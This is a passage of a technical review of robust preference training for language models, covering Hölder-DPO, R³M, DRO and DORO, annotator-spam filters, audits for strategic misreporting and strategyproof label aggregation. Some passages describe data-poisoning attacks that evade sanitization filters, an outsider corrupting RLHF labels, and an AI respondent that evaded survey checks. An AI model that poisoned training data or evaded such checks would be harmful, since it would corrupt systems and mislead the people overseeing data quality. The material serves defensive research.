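R³M limits a contradictory label's influence but never removes it. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) argue that a robust method should let that influence fall to zero, a property statisticians call redescending. Their method, Hölder-DPO, controls how quickly the influence falls with a setting $\gamma$. At the default $\gamma = 2$, a label to which the model gives probability $p$ contributes $2p^3 - 3p^2$ to the loss. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude $6p^2(1-p)^2$, compared with $1-p$ in ordinary DPO.

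| Probability the model gives the label | Pull in DPO | Pull in Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

When A votes outnumber B votes four to one on a pair, ordinary DPO stops at an 80% preference for A, because each B vote then pulls on the model four times as hard as each A vote. In Hölder-DPO, A and B votes on the same pair always pull equally hard, so the model's preference for A keeps rising towards 100%, as it would even with a split of 51 to 49. This calculation assumes that the model trains on that pair alone and runs to convergence. A language model learns from many pairs at once and usually stops training earlier, which would soften the effect.

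The equal pull comes from a property called symmetry: the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant $c$. If a share $q$ of annotators choose A, the average loss is

$$q\,\ell(g) + (1-q)\,\big(c-\ell(g)\big) = (2q-1)\,\ell(g) + \text{constant}$$

so the best $g$ depends only on which answer has the majority. This is useful when random flips affect fewer than half the labels, because the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. It is also why a sincere minority loses all influence. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a compromise called ROPO, which mixes a symmetric loss with the ordinary one and also needs no known rate.

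Fujisawa and colleagues use the trained model to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Their method requires that a model trained on clean data assign almost no probability to a flipped label. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, they estimated contamination of about 25%, and removing the suspected labels improved the trained models, as judged by GPT-4. But the estimate depends on settings such as $\gamma$. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a test, the estimate was 24% with $\gamma$ at 2 and 44% with $\gamma$ at 8.

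On inspection, the labels that the method removed often compared two answers that both complied with a request that a model should refuse. Annotators may rank two such answers differently because one wants the more useful answer and another wants the less dangerous one. The 25% is therefore an estimate of how many labels the model fits poorly, and some of those may be honest.

### Why a badly fitted label need not be false

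Honest labels often contradict a correct reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with no misreporting that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels that perfectly consistent choices would have produced. If a developer removed these labels as errors, the remaining data would make every mild preference look like a certainty.

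A label may also fit badly because the model is too simple. Bukharin and colleagues note that true rewards can change abruptly in some regions, for example if a small change to a question reverses which answer is better. A model whose rewards change only gradually will fit such cases poorly. R³M can treat them as outliers, which improves the model elsewhere but not in those regions.

False labels can fit a reward model very well. Suppose the model correctly scores response A 1 point above response B. An honest annotator who agrees with that gap will still label B as better in 27% of cases, but one who exaggerates the gap to 3 points will do so in only 5%. A method that trims poorly fitting labels would therefore drop the honest annotator's labels about five times as often.

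### What the experiments corrupted

In most experiments, researchers start with labels they treat as correct, corrupt a known share of them, and test whether the trained model still agrees with the original labels.

| Method | Corruption | Result | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 40% random flips, film reviews | Average reward of 0.99 | 0.88 |
| R³M | 25% flips of the clearest pairs, simulated robot | 21% of the achievable return | 9% |
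| R³M | None added, Anthropic dialogues | 64.1% win rate | 59.9% |
| FA-DPO | 40% flips that depend on the pair, AI-labelled answers | 78.9% accuracy | 65.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 40% random flips, multilingual dialogues | 64.7% win rate | 60.2% |

These gains show that the methods can undo the kinds of errors they were designed for. The evidence on preferences that differ between people is much weaker. The flipped labels in the FA-DPO experiment came from the same type of logistic model that the method fits, although the fitted model used only the length features. The film-review experiment kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. Neither experiment included a group that consistently preferred the other answer.

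Some simulated errors resemble sincere preferences. One R³M test used simulated "myopic" judges, who gave more weight to the end of a robot's movement than to its beginning. The researchers treated this as noise, although the judges applied the criterion consistently. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a method that reduces the weight of certain pairs with large gaps. The method outperformed other robust methods in a test where the researchers flipped labels according to length to create a bias towards shorter answers. An annotator who values brevity could produce similar labels, and a method that scores well on this test might ignore that annotator too.

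None of the experiments in the table included annotators who chose their labels to steer the system towards their own values. The test that flipped the labels of the clearest pairs came closest to sabotage, and R³M recovered only a fifth of the achievable return in it. Yang, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that earlier robust algorithms for fixed preference datasets dealt with noise that was not designed to mislead them. They simulated an attacker who intercepts labels during training to produce a chosen policy, and a defence that works if the attacker can change only a limited number of labels. Their attacker is an outsider who changes other people's labels, not an annotator who misreports their own. None of these robust losses gives annotators a reason to be honest, whereas median-based aggregation is designed to do so.

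Protecting against noise can also reduce performance when there is no noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested DPO-PRO on turning health workers' instructions into reward functions. At its most cautious setting, DPO-PRO averaged a reward of 781 without added noise, compared with 877 for ordinary DPO. At the highest noise level, it averaged 499, compared with 400 for DPO. The instructions were sometimes ambiguous. "Midday calls" could mean calls from 12:30 to 3:00 or also include the two hours before, and with noisy data DPO-PRO tended to choose the narrower meaning.

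### Reliability that depends on context

A developer can also use outside information to decide how much each label should count. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own value of the consistency parameter $\beta$, the multiplier on the score gap that some models estimate for each annotator:

$$ \beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

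$D$ is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $k$ determines how sharply $\beta$ falls as $D$ passes $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice judged 10% likely to reflect bias has a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one judged 90% likely has a $\beta$ of 0.02. The judge evaluates the choice as well as the question, so an annotator who avoids a common trap keeps nearly full influence.

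The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, where people rely too much on the first information they receive. They simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. After training, the model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with the same $\beta$ for every label. Unlike the methods that rely on how well labels fit, this method recovered an answer that only a quarter of the labels supported.

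Its success depended on how accurately the judge identified each type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the correct-answer rate was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$. For the four types on which the judge was little better than chance, the difference was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse cases where the judge was systematically wrong.

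That check is possible because the questions have correct answers. On the 80/20 pair, if the judge gave the A votes a 90% chance of bias and the B votes a 10% chance, the trained model would favour B by about 96%. If the pair concerned brevity or politics, the judge's taste would have replaced the preference of four fifths of the annotators. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when an AI model reinterprets what people say they want. They defend their method by limiting it to biases documented in long-running psychology experiments.

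### Protecting small groups can protect manipulators

Some methods protect minorities by giving badly fitted data more weight. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to perform well on its worst cases, in the hope that these include any group it serves badly. One version minimises the average loss on the worst-fitted fraction $\alpha$ of the data, where $\alpha$ is the smallest protected group's share of the data. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to that group.

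With $\alpha$ at 20%, this version learns a 50% probability for A on the 80/20 pair, which gives the minority as much influence as the majority. Whenever the model gives A more than 50%, the worst-fitted fifth of the votes are all for B, and they pull the estimate back towards 50%.

Manipulators can gain the same advantage. Suppose all 100 annotators prefer A, but five report B. An ordinary fit learns a 95% probability that A is preferred. A developer who wants to protect groups as small as 10% trains on the ten worst-fitted labels, which are the five false B labels and five A labels. The model then learns a probability of 50%, so the five false labels count as much as the 95 honest ones. MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off annotator, has a similar weakness.

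*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this sensitivity on a dataset about whether defendants would reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training and very unstable. The researchers then repeatedly trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records it fitted worst, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 records. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly worse but DRO became much worse. They did not test deliberate manipulation.

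Their solution, DORO (Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization), combines the two kinds of protection. At each training step, it discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch with the highest loss as possible outliers and applies DRO to the rest. In the example with five false votes, setting $\varepsilon$ to 5% removes them all, but it would also remove five sincere votes for B in their place.

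DORO can't distinguish sincere annotators from misreporters who give the same labels. Suppose 75 annotators sincerely prefer A, 20 sincerely prefer B, and five falsely report B. All 25 B votes have the same loss, so if DORO discards five of them at random, an average of four will be sincere. The theory requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least as high as the true share of outliers, so a cautious developer will set it high. But DORO can then discard an entire group smaller than $\varepsilon$ before DRO can protect it.

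*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) keeps this basic approach of filtering out the worst-fitted observations first, but replaces DRO's exclusive focus on the worst case with a smoother aversion to uncertainty. *Contextures* (2025) looks back at DORO and questions whether many DRO methods actually perform better when the mix of groups changes. In preference training, *A-IPO* (2025) lists differing human preferences and robustness to noise and attacks among the problems that current methods don't solve effectively.

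If the developer had records of each annotator's group, it could discard only the labels that fit the annotator's own group badly. In the example of 25 B votes, this would flag the five false votes without flagging the 20 sincere ones, unless the manipulators had lied about their group.

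## Checking whether a filter removed manipulation or minority views

A developer can't tell from the cleaned labels alone whether a filter worked, because agreement rises whether the filter removes random clickers or dissenters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that reaching a high agreement score requires eliminating divergent annotators or labels. A fair test needs annotators already identified as bad on other grounds.

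### A test on known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on two datasets in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. The first is DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The second is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023).

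| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Items, all answered by everyone | 350 conversations | 16 questions |
| Scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spam | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Grounds for marking | Suspicious speed, or the same label throughout | Manual review of written answers |

The researchers compared four ways of ranking annotators. MACE estimates how often each annotator is trying to answer correctly. CrowdTruth scores annotators by their agreement with others and gives less weight to ambiguous items. The third method averages each annotator's Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) with every other annotator. The fourth ranks annotators at random. For each method, the researchers removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked annotators and checked how many of the resulting decisions matched the spam marks.

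A filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of the DICES-350 annotators and 81% of the MTurk workers correctly. Each removal raises that accuracy if the person was marked as a spammer and lowers it by the same amount if not, so a filter beats this baseline only while more than half of the people it removes are marked spammers. No method ever beat the baseline on the MTurk survey. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa beat it while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, but CrowdTruth soon fell below it. Accuracy was highest when the filters removed about 2 to 4% of annotators. On DICES-350, 4% is five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained.

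Fleisig and colleagues also measured how filtering affected the range of opinion. CrowdTruth quickly reduced entropy, which falls as annotators agree more, while MACE and kappa reduced it more slowly. CrowdTruth reduced the standard deviation of the labels on both datasets, but MACE and kappa did so only on the MTurk survey.

The researchers measured error as the difference between each item's average label after filtering and its average among the annotators not marked as spam. On the MTurk survey, this error hardly changed until filtering had removed about 5% of annotators, and then it rose. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased it much faster than the other methods did. Results were less clear for KL divergence, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. It stayed fairly steady before rising on the MTurk survey, and fluctuated on DICES-350.

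The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels. That figure reflects how soon these rankings stopped identifying recognisable spammers in two datasets where 15% and 19% of people were marked. It is a reason for caution with other datasets, but a developer with cleaner data might do best to remove nobody.

### Why a constant answer earns a good score

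Most annotators marked as spammers had ordinary scores and an ordinary spread of answers. The minority who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest annotators. This pattern was clearest on DICES-350, where it partly results from the marking criteria, since giving every conversation the same label was one of the grounds for marking someone as a spammer.

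Agreement scores can rate such people highly. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores each annotator by multiplying two numbers. When each annotator picks a single label, the first number is the share of other annotators who picked the same one, averaged over items. The second measures how closely the annotator's label matches everyone else's combined labels, using the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts.

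Suppose that on every conversation 60% of annotators say "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 7% "unsure", which is close to the overall split in DICES-350. In the first round of the calculation, when all annotators have equal weight, three annotators would score as follows.

| Annotator | Agreement with individuals | Match with combined labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" without reading | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
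| Honest, varies in the same proportions as the crowd | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Honest, finds every conversation unsafe | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The annotator who reads nothing scores highest, and the one with a consistent minority view scores lowest. Later rounds give low scorers less weight, so the majority's answer counts for more.

Always giving the same answer loses its advantage when items differ enough. Suppose 90% of annotators say "safe" on half of the conversations and 30% do on the other half, with the rest saying "unsafe". An honest annotator who follows those rates agrees with others 70% of the time, while one who always says "safe" agrees only 60% of the time. A constant answer works best when the same label is the most common on almost every item.

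Fleisig and colleagues confirmed part of this by replacing the real spammers with artificial ones. All three methods were good at detecting spammers who answered at random. Against spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets. MACE detected all of these spammers on DICES-350 but failed on the MTurk survey. The same answer was the most common one for most questions in that survey, so the spammers' answers always matched the ones MACE inferred to be correct.

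Kappa's failure is harder to explain. Someone who always gives one answer has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary, because their agreement equals what chance would produce. If two people both give only that answer, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The result may therefore depend on how the software handled those pairs.

CrowdTruth's designers wanted to preserve disagreement, and its weights reduce the penalty for disagreeing on evenly split items. If 20 annotators split ten to ten, 47% of the possible pairs agree, and the item gets about half the weight of one that splits 19 to one, where 90% agree. But this helps large minorities most. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) uses the lone dissenter in a 19-to-one split as its example of an annotator whom CrowdTruth penalises heavily. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground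 Truth* (2018), which uses the scores to remove spammers, says the aim is to find workers "in constant disagreement" and not to penalise disagreement with the majority. But that description also fits a sincere annotator with consistently unusual values.

### Spam is a different problem from strategy

The spammers in these datasets wanted to finish quickly and get paid. Nothing suggests that they wanted to change a trained system, so the study can't show how well these filters detect strategic misreporting. It does show how many honest people the filters remove. Removing honest people is probably a worse problem with strategists, who take more care to look normal than spammers do.

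The spam marks can also be wrong. The 19 people removed from DICES-350 could include a fast reader, and Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

Better evidence is scarce because researchers rarely keep the labels they filter out. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. In several others, the spammers' labels had been lost, and some had only one removed annotator. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, were unsuitable because neither records known spammers. Both usable datasets contain ratings, so nobody has run this test on comparisons between two answers.

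### How many flagged annotators are manipulators

Even a filter with a high detection rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators manipulate their labels, 100 sincerely hold a minority view and 880 belong to the majority. The filter catches 80% of the manipulators, but also flags 20% of the minority and 5% of the majority. It flags 16 manipulators, 20 minority members and 44 majority members, so only 16 of the 80 flags (20%) are correct.

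The minority makes up a tenth of the annotators but almost a third of those wrongly flagged. The filter classifies 932 of the 1,000 annotators correctly, while flagging nobody would classify 980 correctly. The table shows how the result changes when one quantity varies at a time and the total stays at 1,000.

| Change | Manipulators flagged | Minority flagged | Majority flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
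| None | 16 | 20 | 44 | 20% |
| Catches 95% of manipulators | 19 | 20 | 44 | 23% |
| Flags only 5% of the minority | 16 | 5 | 44 | 25% |
| Flags only 1% of the majority | 16 | 20 | 9 | 36% |
| Flags only 1% of either group | 16 | 1 | 9 | 62% |
| 5 manipulators instead of 20 | 4 | 20 | 45 | 6% |
| 100 manipulators instead of 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 57% |
| 300 minority members instead of 100 | 16 | 60 | 34 | 15% |

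Because there are so few manipulators, catching more of them barely raises the share of flags that are correct, while reducing false flags raises it much more. With 20 manipulators and an 80% detection rate, most flags are correct only if the filter flags fewer than 16 of the 980 honest annotators, or 1.6%. A developer who tunes the filter on the majority alone could reach the fourth row and see an improvement, even though 20 of the 29 honest people the filter then flags belong to the minority.

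In practice the developer knows only the last total, 80 flags, and needs an audit to estimate the rest. The developer has to run the audit, and must keep the removed labels for it, because outsiders seldom have the information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers reported how researchers recruited annotators for about 90% of the tasks, but gave the guidelines for only 34% and described any training for only 19%. They also often omitted annotators' backgrounds and how the researchers resolved disagreements.

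### Removal rates by group and viewpoint

The simplest check is to compare how often the filter removes people from different groups. This is possible for DICES-350 because Aroyo and colleagues published the pool's make-up before and after they removed the 19 annotators.

| Group | Before | Removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
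| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

If the researchers had removed 19 people at random, a gap this large between men and women would have occurred about 3% of the time. The chance of losing no Latine annotators would have been about 2%, though that is less surprising given that there were five ethnic groups. A developer can use these gaps to decide which removals to check, but they don't show that the removals were unfair, because some groups may have contained more careless raters. Li and co-authors found that people who failed the trap questions in an online survey were more often young and less educated.

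Small groups are hard to check this way. With 100 minority members, a removal rate of 20% clearly stands out from the majority's 5%. With 15 members, the same rates mean about three removals instead of about one, a difference that could easily be chance.

People may also misstate their group. In the MTurk survey, 52% of workers said questions about age led them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. If 30% of the honest annotators in the base-rate example reported the wrong group, the recorded minority would contain 70 real members and 264 others. The filter would then appear to remove 8% of the minority and 6% of the majority, when it actually removes 20% and 5%.

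Viewpoint matters more than background in this check, because a filter can remove dissenters evenly from every demographic group. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports disagreement that no grouping of the annotators could explain. A developer can group annotators by their answers on a separate set of pairs that the filter never uses, then compare removal rates between these groups. But manipulators who imitate a minority will be placed in its group. If all 20 manipulators did so, the group's removal rate would be 36 out of 120, or 30%, which would overstate how often the filter removed sincere members.

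### Label distributions before and after

The next check is how much the filter changed the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, report that a consistency filter changed 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. The developer should compare the filter's effect on the labels with the effect of removing the same number of annotators at random, repeated many times.

The direction of the change in entropy doesn't show whom the filter removed. Removing either random clickers or dissenters lowers entropy, while removing people who always give the most common answer raises it. Unlike Fleisig and colleagues, the developer has no list of spammers and can't calculate what the honest distribution would have been.

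Averages can also improve while the filter removes honest annotators. In the base-rate example, suppose the minority and the manipulators choose answer B on a pair and everyone else chooses A. Among honest annotators, B's share is 10.2%. The filter moves B's overall share from 12% to 9.1%, which is closer to the honest share, even though the filter removes a fifth of the minority. If the manipulators instead side with the majority, the filter moves B's share from 10% to 8.7%, which is further from the honest share. An audit therefore needs to examine many subjects separately, including those on which nobody has a reason to manipulate.

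### Accuracy on held-out minority judgments

To check how a filter affects what the trained system learns, the developer can fit one reward model to all the labels and another to the filtered ones, then test both on minority members' judgments that neither model has seen. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) calls for audits of this process before a system is released.

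Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy on the minority's judgments. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. If the minority supplies 10% of the test judgments, a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only one point, and a small gain on the rest would hide it.

Accuracy also ignores how strongly the model favours an answer. If a filter shifts the model's prediction for a pair of answers from 80/20 to 95/5, the model still picks the same winner, so its accuracy on the minority's judgments doesn't change. The developer should therefore also record the probability the model gives to each judgment. In this example, the probability of the minority's judgment falls from 20% to 5%.

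The test is reliable only if its judgments are. If they passed through the same filter, the people it removed are missing from the test too. If they were not filtered, some may come from manipulators posing as minority members, and a filter that correctly ignores those people will appear to do harm. It is safer to use judgments from a batch that annotators knew would not be used for training, though a committed manipulator may lie there as well. The test also needs to be large, since detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 judgments if the developer tests each model on a different set, and fewer if the developer tests both on the same set.

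### Planted manipulators

To estimate how many manipulators the filter catches, a developer can add some and count. The artificial spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' study show why one kind isn't enough, since a developer who planted only random clickers would have concluded that all three methods worked. A useful set would include:

- people who click at random, and others who always give the commonest answer
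- saboteurs who choose the worse answer
- annotators who exaggerate their real values on every pair
- annotators who are honest except on one subject
- a group of accounts that coordinate their labels
- an AI agent that answers in place of a person

The last kind is no longer far-fetched. Political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that evaded a wide range of standard survey checks, according to the abstract reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

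The developer should also plant honest dissenters, for example by recruiting people known to hold a minority view and asking them to label carefully. Without them, the test measures only the detection rate, which mattered least in the base-rate table.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the filter catches 16 of 20 planted manipulators, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Even a perfect result can mislead. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test by the survey platform Prolific, whose checker identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and misflagged none of the 124 completed by humans. This suggests that a check for AI use can work better than a check for unusual answers. But zero errors in 124 cases is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to 2.4%. Among 980 honest annotators, that rate would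 produce 23 false flags, more than the 20 planted manipulators.

Planted cases also overstate how well a filter works against people who adapt, so the detection rate on them is best read as an upper limit. The developer's staff build these cases from tricks they already know, and may adjust the filter until it catches them. A real manipulator can open several accounts, see which ones survive, and copy those. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that filters stopped existing attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but attacks that were designed to do so raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29% by adding only 3% of bad data.

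### Manual review of a sample

Reviewers can read the records of some annotators, including their labels, timing and written reasons. They should see flagged and unflagged annotators mixed together, without knowing which are which, because knowing would tend to bias them toward agreeing with the filter.

Review works well on crude cases, such as the spam that Huang and colleagues found in their survey by reading free-text answers. It works badly on strategists, who can write sensible reasons for false labels. It is also inefficient at finding manipulators the filter missed. In the base-rate example, four remain among 920 unflagged annotators, so a random sample of 100 would miss all four 63% of the time.

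Reviewers bring their own standards as well. In DICES-350, the safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, and in most of those cases the experts said "unsafe" where the raters said "safe". A reviewer who treated such differences as signs of bad work would fail a large share of honest raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives the example of coded language that only members of the targeted minority may recognise. A reviewer from outside that group could mistake a correct "unsafe" label for a random click, so the review team needs people who share the views and backgrounds of the raters most often flagged.

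### When manipulators drown out a minority

Leaving suspect accounts in the data can also harm minorities, because a few false accounts affect a group of 15 much more than a majority of 880. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a general version of this for classifiers with two possible outputs. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data can make any learning method treat two groups unequally to some degree, however much data there is. The unavoidable gap is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data. The attacker can do this without lowering the classifier's overall accuracy, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss it.

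The theorem covers the worst case, in which an attacker knows everything about the data and the method. The concern is still sound and is a good reason to look for manipulators. Whether a filter helps depends on what it uses as evidence.

Suppose the 20 accounts in the earlier example, which falsely claim to belong to a group with 15 real members, label as the majority does to drown out the group's view. A filter based on agreement treats these impostors as good annotators. If it removes 20% of the real members and 5% of the impostors, 12 real members and 19 impostors remain. The filter makes the problem worse, because the real members' share of the recorded group falls from 43% to 39%.

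If the impostors instead copy the group's own labels to exaggerate its size, the filter can't distinguish them from real members and removes the same fraction of both. The impostors' share of the group stays the same, and the group loses sincere members it needs. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, random spam did little damage to the estimates of the minority's views, while a shortage of minority annotators was hard to make up for. Random spam is milder than a coordinated attack, but the comparison suggests that losing sincere members can hurt a small group more than keeping some careless annotators.

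Filtering on evidence unrelated to the group's opinions gives a different result. If shared payment details identified 16 of the 20 impostors and none of the 15 real members, removing those 16 would raise the real members' share from 43% to 79%.

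## Responding to a suspected annotator

When manipulators are rare, most annotators a filter flags will be honest. A developer should therefore start with responses that do little harm to an honest person, and move to stronger ones only as evidence accumulates.

| Response | What justifies it | Cost if the annotator is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same questions again | An unusual label or a low agreement score | A little extra work |
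| Ask for reasons | Unusual answers that stay the same on repetition | Pressure to give the expected answer |
| Collect labels from similar people | A stable view that few others had the chance to express | Money and time, but no loss of influence |
| Cap influence | Nothing about this person, if the cap applies to everyone | A strong preference counts as a moderate one |
| Model the group separately | Several unconnected people who share the view | The group's average may misrepresent the individual |
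| Reduce weight | Contradictory answers to repeated questions | The view counts for less than its share |
| Exclude | Proof of duplicate accounts, or labels that repeatedly follow a stake | The view may vanish from the data, and the annotator loses work |

When asking again, the developer can also make clear whose judgment they want. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designers' view, while a question addressed to the annotator "as a representative of the community" calls for the public's. An annotator who picks the short answer under one wording and the long answer under the other probably misunderstood their role the first time.

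A developer who asks a suspected annotator to explain their labels should include some pairs on which the annotator agreed with the majority. If the developer asks only about the unusual labels, the annotator can tell which answers the developer disliked and may change them to keep the job.

Labels from a few people similar to a suspected annotator can help show whether the annotator is misreporting, but they help much less if the annotator's stated view is rare in their community. If half of the community holds the view, the chance that none of five randomly chosen members shares it is 3%. If a tenth holds it, the chance is 59%, so disagreement from all five is weak evidence of misreporting.

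A cap can limit how many labels each person contributes, as well as the estimated strength of their preferences. If one person supplies 500 of 10,000 labels, a limit of 100 would cut their share of the data from 5% to about 1%.

Reducing an annotator's weight makes sense when their labels are noisy, because inconsistent labels carry less information. It is a poor compromise when the developer only suspects manipulation. If three of ten annotators share a view, halving their weight cuts their share from 30% to 18%. If they are sincere, the system underrepresents them, and if they are lying, they keep more than half of their influence. When the developer averages people's reports, a liar can also offset a lower weight by exaggerating more.

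Excluding an annotator should require more than one positive test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 annotators are strategic, and a test of whether labels follow the annotator's stake detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A flagged annotator then has about a 25% chance of being strategic. If the test flags the same person again on new pairs, and the errors in the two rounds are independent, the chance rises to about 84%. Even then, the developer can often drop the labels on one subject and keep the rest, since someone who misreports their preferences on questions about landlords may still judge recipes honestly.

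### Choosing a response from three results

An investigator can narrow down the cause by checking whether the annotator is consistent, whether others independently share the annotator's view, and whether the labels shift towards the annotator's interest when they count.

| Consistent | Others share the view | Labels follow the stake | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Minority view | Keep at full weight and recruit more people who hold it |
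| Yes | No | No | Rare sincere view, or a strategist who never drops the act | Keep, under the same cap as everyone else |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Group with a common interest, or a campaign | Look for links between accounts, and get labels from people without the stake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Strategic misreporting | Test again, then drop the labels on that subject |
| No | Yes | No | Weak preferences or an unclear question | Rewrite the question and allow "about the same" |
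| No | No | No | Noise | Ask again, then reduce weight |
| No | Either | Yes | Part-time manipulation, or a false alarm | Test again on new pairs, with less weight on that subject meanwhile |

The developer has to measure an annotator's consistency separately in batches that count toward training and batches that don't. If the two were pooled, a strategic annotator who tells the truth only when labels don't count would contradict themselves between batches and look careless. The developer also can't replace suspicious labels with the same person's labels from batches that didn't count, because it promised not to train on those.

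Most developers will not have run the third kind of test. Without it, the first two results can justify giving noisy annotators a lower weight or modeling a group separately, but not excluding anyone for their motives. The table also doesn't distinguish between the two causes in its second row, so the developer needs a response that works for both.

### Rules that make the motive irrelevant

Some rules for combining labels are strategyproof, meaning that they give annotators no reason to lie, so the developer doesn't have to decide who is lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each annotator, the other people's reports fix a menu of possible systems and the rule selects that annotator's favourite from it. Lying can't add anything to the menu, so it can't get the annotator a system they like better.

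Holding a separate majority vote on each question the system will face gives annotators no reason to misreport, because votes record only which answer they prefer, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Following a randomly chosen annotator also gives them no reason to misreport, because a false answer would only waste their own turn. If seven of ten people prefer answer A and three prefer B, the vote always produces A, while the random rule produces B 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one trained model can reproduce the average effect of the random rule, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each annotator.

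These proofs start from people's reported values and leave out the problem of estimating them from noisy labels. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, starts from the labels themselves. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's labels. This gives the annotator's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights on features such as length or politeness that make their labels most probable.
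2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set that contains all the weights the labels leave plausible.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the plausible median that is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

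The method assumes that values are weighted sums of known features and that the available policies can raise or lower the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median matters.

Suppose five annotators give length the weights -2, -1, -0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is -0.4 and the median is -0.5, so both favour short answers. If the last annotator reports 10 instead of 1, the mean rises to 1.4 and favours long answers, but the median stays at -0.5. Reporting a weight below -0.5 would move the median further from what this annotator wants.

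With precise knowledge of everyone's reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. With a limited number of labels, a person with a weight of 0.5 may have a confidence set that extends below zero, so the method might count them as opposed to length. Exaggerating avoids that risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, annotator $i$ gains no more from misreporting than

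$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

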